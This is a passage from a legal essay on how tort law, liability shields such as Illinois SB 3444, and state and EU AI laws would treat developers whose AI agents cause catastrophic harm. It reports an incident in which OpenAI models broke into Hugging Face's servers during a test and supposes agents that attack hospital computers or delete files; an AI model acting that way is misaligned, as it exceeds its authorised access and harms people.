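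Weil recognises the problem, and would require developers to carry liability insurance before using a model, even internally. An insurer able to pay $200 billion would charge a premium roughly equal to the expected harm. Including that premium, the basic programme would cost the company about $2 billion and the comprehensive one $400 million, so the company would choose the comprehensive programme. But Weil accepts that some risks are too large to insure, or too likely to hit many policyholders at once.

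### Punitive damages for disasters that did not happen

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes a form of punitive damages for uninsurable risks. When an AI system causes a small harm that the developer can pay for, the court would add a sum for the catastrophe that the same conduct might have caused.

Suppose the company with $5 billion runs an AI agent that has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a $2 million break-in and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The disaster accounts for $100 million of expected harm, but the company expects to pay only $500,000 of that because it would go bankrupt after the first $5 billion. It has no financial reason to care about the other $99.5 million. Now suppose courts award $995 million in punitive damages whenever the break-in happens. The company has a 1 in 10 chance of paying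 this, so its expected costs rise by the missing $99.5 million. It can afford the award, so the threat is credible.

The award depends heavily on the chance of disaster, which somebody has to guess. If the true chance is one in a million, the right award is about $10 million. An award of $995 million would also be almost 500 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten times or more will be constitutional. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, listed the limits on punitive damages and the requirement that plaintiffs prove negligence as two main faults in current law.

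The company might also find a way to stop the break-ins without making a disaster less likely. If it blocks the agent from the few databases the agent tends to attack, which cuts the chance of a break-in to 1 in 1,000, it expects to pay only about $1 million in punitive damages. A disaster is as likely as before, and there will be fewer small incidents to warn anybody. In a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agreed that this was a potential problem. He wants the size of the award to depend on how much the precautions against the small harm would also reduce the large risk. That would help, but a court would need to understand the system well to estimate that reduction.

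Ramakrishnan also warns that a developer that expects to lose a liability case large enough to ruin it may take bigger risks in the meantime, hoping to earn enough to survive. The prospect of a $995 million award could have this effect on a company already short of money.

Ramakrishnan doesn't think negligence liability solves the problem of catastrophes either. In 2024 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, but he has since changed his mind because highly dangerous capabilities are emerging. He wants officials or independent experts to check developers' work before anyone gets hurt, partly because the fear of lawsuits can discourage companies from investigating dangers.

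### What happens to the grades of fault

Under strict liability, a developer that ignored its testers' warnings owes the same compensation as one that did everything right. The grade of fault would still matter for punishment, but Weil would weaken even that link. He suggests that courts consider punitive damages in cases like the OpenAI break-in, although he doesn't think the company was obviously careless. (Illinois legislators have considered the opposite approach in a bill, SB 3444, that would shield developers from some claims unless they acted recklessly or intentionally.)

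Ramakrishnan doubts that courts would stop caring about fault under strict liability. Judges often accept weaker proof of causation when a defendant has clearly been careless, and he expects them to keep doing so without admitting it. Fault would also still matter because, to put AI development in the same category as keeping tigers, a court has to find that serious danger remains after reasonable care, which requires at least a rough idea of what reasonable care is. But the court could settle this once for the whole activity, whereas under negligence a jury has to judge each developer's conduct.

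### Where a standard of care might come from

The malfunction doctrine would help a plaintiff reach a jury, but once the developer describes its precautions, the jury still has to decide whether they were good enough. Developers' own statements can help it decide. California and New York have passed laws that require large developers to publish their procedures for managing catastrophic risks. If a company promises to test every model for hacking and then skips a test, the plaintiff can read the promise to the jury. American courts usually treat a company's own rules as evidence of reasonable care, not as the definition of it. This is sensible, since a company could otherwise protect itself by promising very little.

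Ramakrishnan instead uses developers' promises to governments to show that a duty exists. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also challenges the assumption that voluntary commitments are unenforceable.

Juries can also look at what competitors do, as *The T.J. Hooper* allows. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could go much further and make a developer's directors and officers personally liable if it left out a precaution that a comparable company used and the omission plausibly led to a catastrophe. This might also help with insolvency, because executives who could lose their houses may care about a disaster that their company can't pay for.

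The newest possible source is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of these measures. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are to hire the auditors by the end of December and have set dates in January for standards on their internal controls.

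A plaintiff could plausibly use these standards even though no law requires anyone to follow them. If a company that signed the Accord never hired an auditor, a jury might well find that careless, and a developer that didn't sign would have to explain why it did less than its competitors. But the companies will write the standards themselves, and Hand's judgment allows a court to find a whole industry's standards too low. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method, so two companies could both comply while doing very different amounts of work.

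In one of the promises, as printed in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company undertakes to "ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Read literally, this is a guarantee, and a company would break it whenever a model accessed a system in an unintended way, however careful the company had been. A court would more likely treat it as a promise to make a serious effort.

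Most of the Accord is about who should check the models. It doesn't specify how much danger may remain when a company releases one. A developer could set up everything the Accord calls for, learn from its auditor that a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and release it the next day. The new standards would help a jury judge that decision only if they set a maximum acceptable risk.

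## Liability only for recklessness or intent

Some legislators would hold an AI developer liable for the largest disasters only if it caused them intentionally or recklessly. A developer that was merely careless would owe nothing, so juries would not consider whether its precautions were good enough. Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, put this rule in SB 3444, a bill he filed in the Illinois Senate on 4 February 2026. The bill never became law, but its text shows how a recklessness threshold for AI developers would work.

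### What the bill would have shielded

The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), covers "frontier models", which are AI models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computational operations or cost more than $100 million in computing.

The shield applies only to "critical harm", which means the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, caused in one of two ways. Either somebody creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model, with no meaningful human intervention, does something that would be a crime if a human did it. The crime must be one that requires intent, recklessness or negligence, so a court would have to assess the AI's conduct as if it were a person's before assessing the developer's.

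A developer would not be liable for critical harm that it did not cause "intentionally or recklessly", as long as it had published two documents. The first is a safety protocol, which the developer must also have followed before the release. It summarises how the developer tests for foreseeable critical harms, which test results would make it act, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it will watch for harm after the release. The second is a report on the test results and what the developer did about any risks it found, due on the day of release. The developer may redact trade secrets from both. The bill sets no minimum standard for the precautions. For example, the protocol must explain whether the developer uses outside testers, but the developer doesn't have to use any.

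A developer would not have to publish anything new if it didn't reasonably foresee a material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol of its own would count as compliant if it agreed to be bound by the European Union's safety requirements for general-purpose models or let a US federal agency evaluate its models. Following another state's similar framework would also count as compliance. The whole act would lapse once the federal government adopted overlapping rules.

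The threshold of 100 people means that a developer can owe less when more people die. Suppose a developer carelessly releases an AI agent that, acting alone, kills 99 people, and courts value each death at $10 million. Under ordinary negligence law, the developer owes $990 million. If the agent kills one more person, the developer owes nothing. The developer's lawyers might well try to prove that the agent caused a hundredth death.

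### The arguments over the shield

OpenAI testified in favour of the bill. PPC Land (2026), drawing on reports in Wired and Politico, quotes Caitlin Niedermeyer of the company's global affairs team, who wanted to avoid "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and thought state laws could help if they led towards a federal system. A spokesperson said the approach would reduce serious risks from the most advanced systems while letting Illinois people and businesses use them. These are reasons for uniform rules and access to AI, but not for excusing a careless developer from compensating the people it injures.

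OpenAI soon stopped defending that part of the bill. In written testimony, Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor", according to a May report from the newsletter Transformer, reprinted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). She explained that OpenAI had not mentioned the shield in its earlier testimony and that some people had taken this as an endorsement.

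There is still a better case for the shield than the one OpenAI offered. Ramakrishnan's worry that strict liability would make developers withhold useful answers may apply to negligence too. A jury that has just heard about hundreds of deaths may mistake bad luck for carelessness, and a developer that expects this will be too cautious. A recklessness rule would reassure a company that made an honest effort.

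American federal law already gives this kind of protection to makers of vaccines and drugs for public health emergencies. The PREP Act of 2005 shields them from nearly all claims except those for wilful misconduct, but Congress also provided for a fund to compensate people seriously injured by these products. SB 3444 has no such fund, so the victims of a careless release would bear the loss themselves.

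Several critics objected to the shield. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, as saying that intent or recklessness is not a common standard for companies engaged in highly dangerous activities. Liability for such activities, which include blasting and keeping tigers, typically doesn't depend on fault. Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about whether AI development belongs in this category. Lior also thought that intent would be very hard to prove. The bill would let victims prove recklessness instead, though this too requires evidence of what managers knew.

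Weil told Munis that developers would get "near total protection" in exchange for a very weak requirement. He seems to be right about the exchange, because the largest developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily and would have received the protection for doing little more.

Other opponents overstated their case. Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", although a reckless developer would still have been liable. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI project said that 90% of people polled in Illinois were against exempting AI companies from liability. As he described it, the question left out the exception for recklessness, so the poll is weak evidence of what people thought of this rule.

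PPC Land compares the bill with the law on nuclear accidents, which makes companies liable without fault and backs this with industry-funded insurance pools. These pools paid out about $71 million after Three Mile Island. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI suggested that AI companies should have to carry insurance too, because insurers would then try to estimate the risks. Weil was wary of copying only the part of the nuclear system in which the government covers the largest losses. Experts know fairly well which rules prevent nuclear accidents, but they have no such agreement about AI.

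A recklessness threshold also gives companies a reason not to test for flaws. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a hidden flaw, which would have a 2% chance of causing $2 billion of harm. A $1 million test would find the flaw and a $10 million repair would remove it. Testing and repairing cost $2 million on average and avert $4 million of expected harm, so a company liable for negligence will run the test. Under SB 3444, a company that runs the test and finds the flaw has to repair it or risk a finding of recklessness. A company that never runs the test saves the $2 million and, if the harm occurs, can say it didn't know about the flaw. The company's protocol prevents this only if it promises the test, and the company writes the protocol itself.

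### What the wording leaves open

The bill doesn't define "recklessly". The Illinois criminal code follows the *Model Penal Code* and requires conscious disregard of a risk. But Illinois civil courts have long used another category, "willful and wanton" conduct, which can include carelessly failing to discover a danger that ordinary care would have revealed. If a judge applied that standard, the bill would protect far fewer negligent developers from liability.

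The bill also doesn't specify who has to prove recklessness. PPC Land assumes that the victims do, and Lior seems to assume the same. Victims could argue that a company claiming an exemption should have to show that it qualifies. This matters because whoever has the burden of proof loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

The bill also leaves unclear what the developer must have been reckless about. Suppose a developer's managers know that an agent often deletes customers' files and release it anyway, and the agent then shuts down ventilators in several hospitals, killing patients in a way nobody had imagined. The release was reckless only with respect to the files. Under the bill, the question is whether the developer recklessly caused "the critical harms", which suggests that it must have disregarded a risk of something like those deaths. The *Model Penal Code* has a similar rule, under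 which the result must generally fall within the risk the person was aware of, or at least involve the same kind of harm. On this reading the developer keeps the liability shield, but it would lose the shield if a reckless release were enough.

A developer might also discover a danger months after a careful release and leave the model running. The word "cause" is probably broad enough to cover a reckless failure to withdraw the model. The publishing conditions help less, because they require the developer to have followed its protocol only "prior to the release". A developer could promise to monitor its model, stop monitoring the day after release and still meet those conditions.

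The word "cause" creates a more serious problem in misuse cases. The definition of critical harm includes harm that a model "caused or materially enabled", but the exception covers only harm that the developer recklessly caused. If terrorists build a weapon with a model's help, the developer could argue that it enabled the deaths but the terrorists caused them. A court that accepted this argument would protect even a developer that had ignored its own testers' warnings about weapons. I doubt Cunningham intended this result, but the text allows it.

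The alternative ways to comply are badly drafted too. A developer that uses the European or federal route "shall be deemed to have complied with subsection (a)", which contains the fault condition as well as the publishing conditions. Under a literal reading, a developer could satisfy the bill's ban on recklessness by signing an agreement. The official synopsis supports a narrower reading, in which the agreement replaces only the publishing conditions.

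Some of this might have changed in committee. Cunningham wrote to Politico in April that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief for developers, and that Illinois would continue to hold companies responsible for negligence. There was no final version, because the bill went back to the Senate's Assignments committee on 22 May after three extensions of its deadline, the last action listed in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

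### The bill Anthropic preferred

Anthropic supported Illinois SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which Senator Mary Edly-Allen had filed the day before Cunningham filed his bill. It would have required large developers to publish a safety plan, follow it, report incidents and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have barred them from using or deploying a frontier model if doing so would pose an "unreasonable catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or destroying more than $1 billion of property in a single incident.

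This rule resembles negligence because it depends on what was foreseeable and reasonable, not on what managers were aware of. Unlike a negligence claim, it applies even if nobody has been hurt. It also covers models that a developer uses only internally. But the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can collect it.

SB 3261 requires companies with large chatbots to plan for a child's death, injury or severe distress and to report such harm, with penalties of up to $50,000 for violations. Munis reports that the bill would make developers liable if their model caused this harm, but the text doesn't go that far, because it creates no claim for the child's family. The bill defines a child safety risk as a risk that the chatbot will behave in a way that would count as intentionally or recklessly harming a child if a human did it. "Recklessly" therefore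 describes the chatbot's behavior, and the definition doesn't depend on what the developer knew.

In May, Edly-Allen put a revised version into an older bill, SB 315, which Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, and lists Cunningham as a co-sponsor. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

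Illinois's new *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has no liability shield and expressly preserves victims' claims under existing law, but it lacks SB 3261's ban on unreasonably risky releases. A large developer must publish a framework, follow it, submit to yearly audits, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements. Violations can bring penalties of up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones. The law counts a developer as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so a first penalty cannot exceed 0.2% of a year's revenue.

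Another Illinois bill, HB 5044, took the opposite approach to Cunningham's. It would treat chatbots as products and allow courts to hold their providers strictly liable. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, testified in favour of it.

### The fault that other laws require

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have set a negligence standard for developers of the most expensive models. They would have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He said this was mainly because it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how dangerous their uses were, so the veto was not a judgment on the reasonable care standard.

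SB 53, which California adopted a year later, contains no such duty. It penalises a large developer for failing to publish or follow its framework, failing to report an incident, or making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A developer that breaks its framework violates the law whether it does so recklessly or by innocent mistake. Fault matters mainly for misleading statements, which the law excuses if the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances.

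New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited releases that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to amend it to resemble California's law, and the amended act drops the prohibition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three states' laws "substantially harmonized" and predicts that they will work as a national standard.

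European law uses grades of fault. Article 101 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose model that "intentionally or negligently" breaks its obligations under the Act. For the most capable models, those obligations include assessing and reducing systemic risks. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The word "recklessness" isn't in the article, but a reckless provider can still be fined because it has also been negligent.

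Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, an injured person must prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anybody was at fault. The directive covers products, including software, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence in some circumstances.

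The differences show up in a case of mere negligence. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue spends $500 million on computing to train an AI agent. Its competitors test whether their agents will break into hospital computers, but nobody at the company thinks to do so. After the agent goes on sale, it shuts down machines in a group of hospitals without any human telling it to, and 120 patients die. The company's published safety framework doesn't mention such a test, and the company follows the framework and reports the deaths on time. The table treats each law as fully in force where the deaths happen.

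| Law | What triggers it | Penalty for the careless release | Compensation for the families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 (stalled) | Recklessness or intent | None | None |
| Illinois SB 3261 (replaced by SB 315) | Unreasonable catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million | Ordinary negligence claim |
| Illinois SB 315 | Breach of a listed duty | None | Ordinary negligence claim |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Lack of reasonable care | Up to $50 million, or 10% of the computing cost | Ordinary negligence claim |
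| California SB 53 | Breach of a listed duty | None | Ordinary negligence claim |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Breach of a listed duty | None | Ordinary negligence claim |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Negligent or intentional breach of the Act | Up to $600 million, if the Act required the test | None under this article |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Defective product | None | Yes, without proof of fault |

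The three American laws that governors have signed impose no penalty here because the company kept its promises. If it had promised the test and then skipped it, it could owe about $1 million, which gives developers a reason to promise less. These laws leave the families to sue for negligence over the careless release itself, with all the problems of proof that Ramakrishnan describes. SB 3444 is the only one of the eight that would have taken that claim away.

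### Whether jurors can apply the line

Under SB 3444, the families' whole claim depends on whether a jury finds the company reckless or only negligent. At $10 million per death, the company in the example owes $1.2 billion in the first case and nothing in the second. This would be a poor rule if ordinary people couldn't tell recklessness from negligence.

In *Sorting Guilty Minds* (2011), Shen, Hoffman and colleagues asked members of the public to judge short scenarios in which a person caused harm, and varied his state of mind between the four grades of the *Model Penal Code* and blamelessness. Participants regularly distinguished purposeful, negligent and blameless conduct, even without the Code's definitions, but they could not reliably distinguish knowing conduct from reckless conduct. This confusion could add many years to a homicide sentence, because the two grades often separate murder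 from manslaughter.

The result is fairly encouraging for a rule like Cunningham's. People confused knowledge with recklessness, but a developer would lose the shield for either, so a juror who mixed them up would still reach the right verdict. It also seems easier to judge whether a person noticed a risk at all than how certain he was of the harm.

*Decoding Guilty Minds* (Ginther, Shen and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up, reported six studies of how people judge what someone knew about a fact, such as whether the briefcase he was carrying contained drugs. With little or no training, Americans eligible for jury service applied the Code's scale largely as its drafters had assumed they would. They also tended to think recklessness was enough for punishment in situations where legislatures and courts usually require knowledge. This lends some support to recklessness as a threshold for punishing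 developers, but not for requiring them to pay compensation, which the participants weren't asked about.

Real trials would be harder than these experiments. A researcher can write a scenario about one person whose state of mind is fairly plain, but a jury in an AI case would have to work out what a whole company knew, and the bill doesn't specify whose awareness counts.

Jury mistakes would make the rule less accurate but would not remove its effect. If juries chose the wrong grade of fault one time in five, a negligent developer in the hospital case would expect to pay $240 million and a reckless one $960 million. Both would still have a reason to be careful, and the reckless one would have more. However, the families of patients killed by a negligent developer would be compensated only if the jury chose the wrong grade.

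## Whether a risk nobody has measured can be taken recklessly or negligently

Jurors who can tell recklessness from negligence may still not know how to judge a danger of unknown size. Suppose an AI developer's testers find that a new agent sometimes tries to break into other computers. They can't say whether the chance of a disaster after release is one in 20 or one in 10,000, and the managers release the agent anyway. If the disaster happens, the company's lawyers will argue that nobody can consciously disregard a "substantial" risk without knowing how big it is. That argument is a fairly good answer to the charge that the company shouldn't have released the agent at all, but a much weaker answer to the charge that it should have found out more first.

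### What the managers must be aware of

English criminal law has the simplest test of awareness. A person is reckless about a result if he is aware of a risk that it will occur and it is unreasonable, in the circumstances known to him, to take that risk. According to e-lawresources' *R v G & R*, the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, set out this test when it quashed the convictions of two boys, aged 11 and 12. They had lit newspapers outside a shop, thrown them under a wheelie bin and left, assuming that the flames would go out. The fire spread to the shop and caused over £1 million of damage.

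That test refers to "a risk" without specifying its size. Managers who have read the testers' report know there is a risk, so they are aware enough for English law even if the report gives no probability. Some other jurisdictions require more, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Recklessness in Australia and other common law jurisdictions*.

| Jurisdiction | What the accused must have foreseen | Managers who think harm possible but can't say how likely |
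|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | A risk that it is unreasonable to take | Aware enough |
| New South Wales, for offences against the person other than murder | The possibility of harm | Aware enough |
| Australian federal law | A substantial risk that it is unjustifiable to take | Depends on the meaning of "substantial" |
| Victoria, for offences against the person | That harm is probable | Not reckless |

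In Victoria, knowing that something "might occur" is not enough for recklessness, so it is hard to take an unmeasured risk recklessly there. The law in most American states resembles Australian federal law because it follows the *Model Penal Code*.

American civil courts often look to the Restatement of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of the law on civil wrongs. Under the Restatement (Third), a person can be reckless without being aware of a risk if he knows facts that would make it obvious to someone else in his position. The earlier Restatement (Second), which Justia's *CACI No. 3113. “Recklessness” Explained* quotes in its notes on a California jury instruction, has a similar rule. Suppose the managers read that the agent attacked other computers in a tenth of its tests, and persuade themselves that this means nothing. They could be reckless under either version, but they would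 have a defence in an English criminal court if the jury believed them.

Henderson and Twerski (2001), in *Intent and Recklessness in Torts*, wanted tort law to define recklessness for its own purposes and leave criminal law to do the same. Rapp (2008), in *The Wreckage of Recklessness*, thinks this may be unrealistic, since the same judges hear both kinds of case. He also doubts that courts can easily sort decisions into conscious and unconscious ones, because research on behaviour and the brain suggests that people don't process risk as the legal definition assumes. How courts sort them matters partly because a victim's own carelessness can defeat or reduce a claim for negligence but not one for recklessness, so a user who ignored the developer's warnings may need to prove that the developer was reckless.

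### How big a "substantial" risk is

In April 1997 Nathan Hall, a lift operator and former ski racer, skied out of control straight down a steep, bumpy slope at Vail, Colorado, and hit and killed another skier, Allen Cobb. Two lower courts dismissed the charge of reckless manslaughter. One reasoned that a risk of death is substantial only if death is more likely than not. The Colorado Supreme Court rejected that rule in *People v. Hall* (2000) and sent Hall to trial. It held that whether a risk is substantial depends on how bad the harm would be as well as how likely it is. Its example is a man who loads one chamber of a revolver, points it at someone's head and pulls the trigger. The chance of death is at most one in six, but the risk is plainly substantial.

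None of the witnesses whom the court describes put a figure on the danger from Hall's skiing. The nearest thing to a statistic helped the defence: a detective with eleven years' experience in the county knew of only two other fatal collisions between skiers on the mountain. The court still let the case go ahead, because it thought judges should look at what a person specifically did and not at a general category such as "skiing too fast". By the same reasoning, a developer whose testers had reported something alarming about one model couldn't rely on the fact that most AI models have never caused a disaster. (A jury later convicted Hall of criminally negligent homicide instead, apparently because it wasn't sure that he had noticed the risk.)

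The odds in the revolver example are known, but the shooter would be reckless even if they weren't. Suppose he finds the gun in a drawer and its owner tells him it may be loaded, but he doesn't know how many bullets are in it, if any. If he points it at somebody and pulls the trigger without opening the cylinder, he is surely still reckless. Even the "one in six" in the original example only describes the shooter's uncertainty, since the bullet is already in a particular chamber.

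The developer's lawyers could reply that almost any product might kill someone, so the mere possibility of death can't be enough. They could add that people know roughly how often a gun in a drawer is loaded, whereas sensible experts can disagree about the risk from a new AI model by a factor of hundreds. A prosecutor has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the risk was substantial. If one good expert puts the chance of disaster at 5% and another at 0.01%, the jury could easily have a reasonable doubt. The prosecutor's best answer is the size of the harm. If the disaster would kill 10,000 people, even the lower figure amounts to one expected death, and a court might well call that risk substantial.

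A government guide to Australian federal law, quoted by the Victorian Law Reform Commission, suggests that the drafters chose the word "substantial" for its "irreducible indeterminacy of meaning". The guide also cites a textbook according to which the requirement varies with the social value of the conduct. If the conduct has no value, any risk of harm above a "bare logical possibility" is enough. On this view, deciding whether a risk is substantial requires first asking what justified taking it.

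Another possible defence is that the agent was unpredictable. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes a "responsibility gap", a term Andreas Matthias coined in 2004. The theory is that manufacturers can't be responsible for what an autonomous machine does, because they could not have predicted it. But reckless people seldom predict the particular harm they do. The Colorado Supreme Court cites an earlier case in which a driver had recklessly endangered children because any car on the road that night might have been carrying some. Similarly, managers who know that their agent attacks computers can be reckless without knowing which hospital it will attack.

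### Why "substantially certain" is the wrong test

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers, the news agency AFP asked Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, about the chances of a criminal case. Calo says in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* that the company would have to be "at least reckless", which he explains as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and building or prompting the system anyway.

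Substantial certainty belongs to a higher grade of fault than recklessness. Steenson and Wahlund (2011), in *Appendix*, quote the Restatement (Second)'s definition of *intent*, which covers a person who wants a result or believes that it is "substantially certain" to follow. The *Model Penal Code* uses nearly the same words for knowledge. Kavanaugh (2021), in *Borden v. United States*, a Supreme Court case about reckless assault, gives the example of a man who drives through a neighbourhood at 80 miles per hour and paralyses a child. The man was reckless even though he wasn't practically certain that he would hit anyone. Kavanaugh was dissenting, but the justices on the other side didn't require a higher probability of harm. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has quoted their remark that a reckless person's risk "need not come anywhere close to a likelihood".

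If Calo's wording were the legal test, neither the man with the revolver nor a developer that thought a disaster was as likely as not would be reckless. Ignorance would also become a complete defence, because nobody can be substantially certain of a result whose probability they can't estimate. A liability shield like the one in SB 3444 would then protect almost every developer that didn't intend the harm.

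Calo may have been simplifying for a reporter, and he may still be right that a prosecution would fail. The main federal law against hacking generally requires intentional or knowing conduct, so proving recklessness would often not be enough. But other offences, such as manslaughter, require only recklessness. Readers who took his explanation literally would think developers are safer from those charges than they are.

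### What makes a risk unjustifiable

The Colorado Supreme Court decides whether a risk is justifiable by weighing it against the nature and purpose of the conduct. A surgeon may perform an operation that has a 75% chance of killing the patient if the patient will certainly die without it. An unmeasured risk can be justified in the same way. If the operation were new and nobody knew the odds, the surgeon could still justify it because the patient would otherwise certainly die.

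This argument only partly applies to a developer. The patient may benefit from the operation and has normally agreed to it, but a hospital whose computers the agent attacks may never have heard of the developer. The surgeon also had no safer way to proceed. If a one-hour scan would have shown whether the patient could survive the operation, the surgeon could hardly justify operating without it.

Recklessness also requires a gross deviation from how a reasonable person would behave in the same position. Reasonable people often don't know the odds of harm, but they take precautions, such as checking whether a gun is loaded before playing with it. A court can therefore find a gross deviation without knowing the probability of harm, but it needs some idea of how careful people deal with unmeasured dangers. That is easier to establish for skiing than for a young industry like AI.

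The Restatement (Third) includes a similar comparison in its definition of recklessness. In addition to awareness, it requires that the burden of a precaution be so slight relative to the risk that failing to take it shows indifference. It doesn't specify how great the disproportion must be.

### A test that costs $10 million

Ordinary negligence seems to face the same difficulty, because the Hand formula compares the burden of a precaution with *P* × *L*, the probability of the harm times its severity, and here nobody knows *P*. But Hand didn't expect anyone to know it. He put no numbers into the formula when he set it out in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. Two years later, in *Moisan v. Loftus*, he wrote that statistics on probability were never available, and that the formula was useful at most for showing which factor mattered.

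Suppose that delaying the agent until engineers have removed the danger would cost $200 million, and that a disaster would cost $50 billion. Delay is worthwhile if *P* is above 0.4%, because 0.4% of $50 billion is $200 million. The testers believe that *P* is either 5% or 0.01%, and a further test costing $10 million would reveal which. Let *q* be the chance that *P* is 5%. The expected costs, in millions of dollars, are then:

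- Release now: 2,500*q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 + 2,495*q*
- Delay: 200
- Test first, and delay only if the result is bad: 10 + 200*q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 15 + 195*q*

| Chance that *P* is 5% | Release now | Delay | Test first | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $7.5 million | $200 million | $15.2 million | Release |
| 2% | $54.9 million | $200 million | $18.9 million | Test |
| 50% | $1,252.5 million | $200 million | $112.5 million | Test |
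| 99% | $2,475 million | $200 million | $208 million | Delay |

Testing is the cheapest choice for any *q* from about 0.4% to 95%. An optimist who puts *q* at 2% and a pessimist who puts it at 50% disagree about whether to release an untested agent, but both should want the test. If the company skipped the test, a jury could find it negligent without deciding whose estimate was right.

With the same numbers, skipping the test might be reckless if *q* is high. If *q* is 2%, not testing saves the company $14 million on average and adds $50 million to the expected harm. If *q* is 50%, it saves $110 million and adds $1.25 billion. Skipping the test in the second case looks much more like indifference. A court would still have to find that the managers knew about the danger, or about the facts that made it obvious.

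The victims would also have to prove that the test would have prevented the disaster. If *P* was 0.01%, the test would have come out well, the company would have released the agent and the disaster would have happened anyway. But the disaster is evidence that *P* was high. Even if *q* was only 2% before the disaster, there is now a 91% chance that *P* was 5% and the test would have revealed it, which is more than a civil court requires. Jurors shouldn't use this kind of hindsight to decide whether the company ought to have been worried before the release, though they may find it hard not to.

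These results assume that the test is always right, that the company acts on the result, and that the delay removes the danger completely. If the test misses a dangerous agent one time in five, testing is cheapest only when *q* is between about 0.5% and 28%, and above that the company should delay without testing. The example also assumes that testing is harmless, but the break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test.

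The figure for the cost of delay may also be too low, if it leaves out what other people lose by waiting. Perry (2024) criticises the traditional definition of negligence for ignoring such losses. In one of his examples, a bus driver could slow down at a cost of $50 and spare pedestrians $500 of risk. But the passengers are medical practitioners on their way to a hospital, and their late arrival would cost patients $480, so slowing down does more harm than good. If delaying the AI agent costs outsiders another $300 million, delay is worthwhile only when *P* is above 1%. Testing is then cheapest for any *q* from 0.5% to 98%, so the case for it hardly changes.

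Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán argue in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) that developers have a duty to test AI systems extensively before deployment, since autonomous systems may be less predictable than other technology. In their comparison, someone who knowingly drives with bad brakes is reckless, and someone who has never had the brakes checked is negligent. The managers in the example are more like a driver who has heard the brakes grinding and doesn't take the car to a garage. He doesn't know how bad the brakes are, but he knows enough to have them checked, and if he kills someone he will have trouble convincing a jury that he was merely negligent.

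### When no test would help

Suppose instead that no available test can distinguish a *P* of 5% from one of 0.01%. Spending $10 million on a test would then be a waste, and the company has to choose between releasing the agent and delaying it. Release is cheaper only if *q* is below 7.8%, so the optimist would release and the pessimist would delay. A jury can't call either careless without deciding what *q* was, which is why the lawyers' argument about unknown risks is strongest in this case.

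Other precautions may still make sense over a wide range of *q*. Suppose the company could spend $20 million on restricting which computers the agent can reach, and that this would reduce the loss from a disaster by 90%. Releasing the restricted agent would cost 20.5 + 249.5*q* million dollars on average, which is less than either an unrestricted release or a delay for any *q* from about 0.7% to 72%. A company that didn't take this precaution could be negligent even though no test would have been informative.

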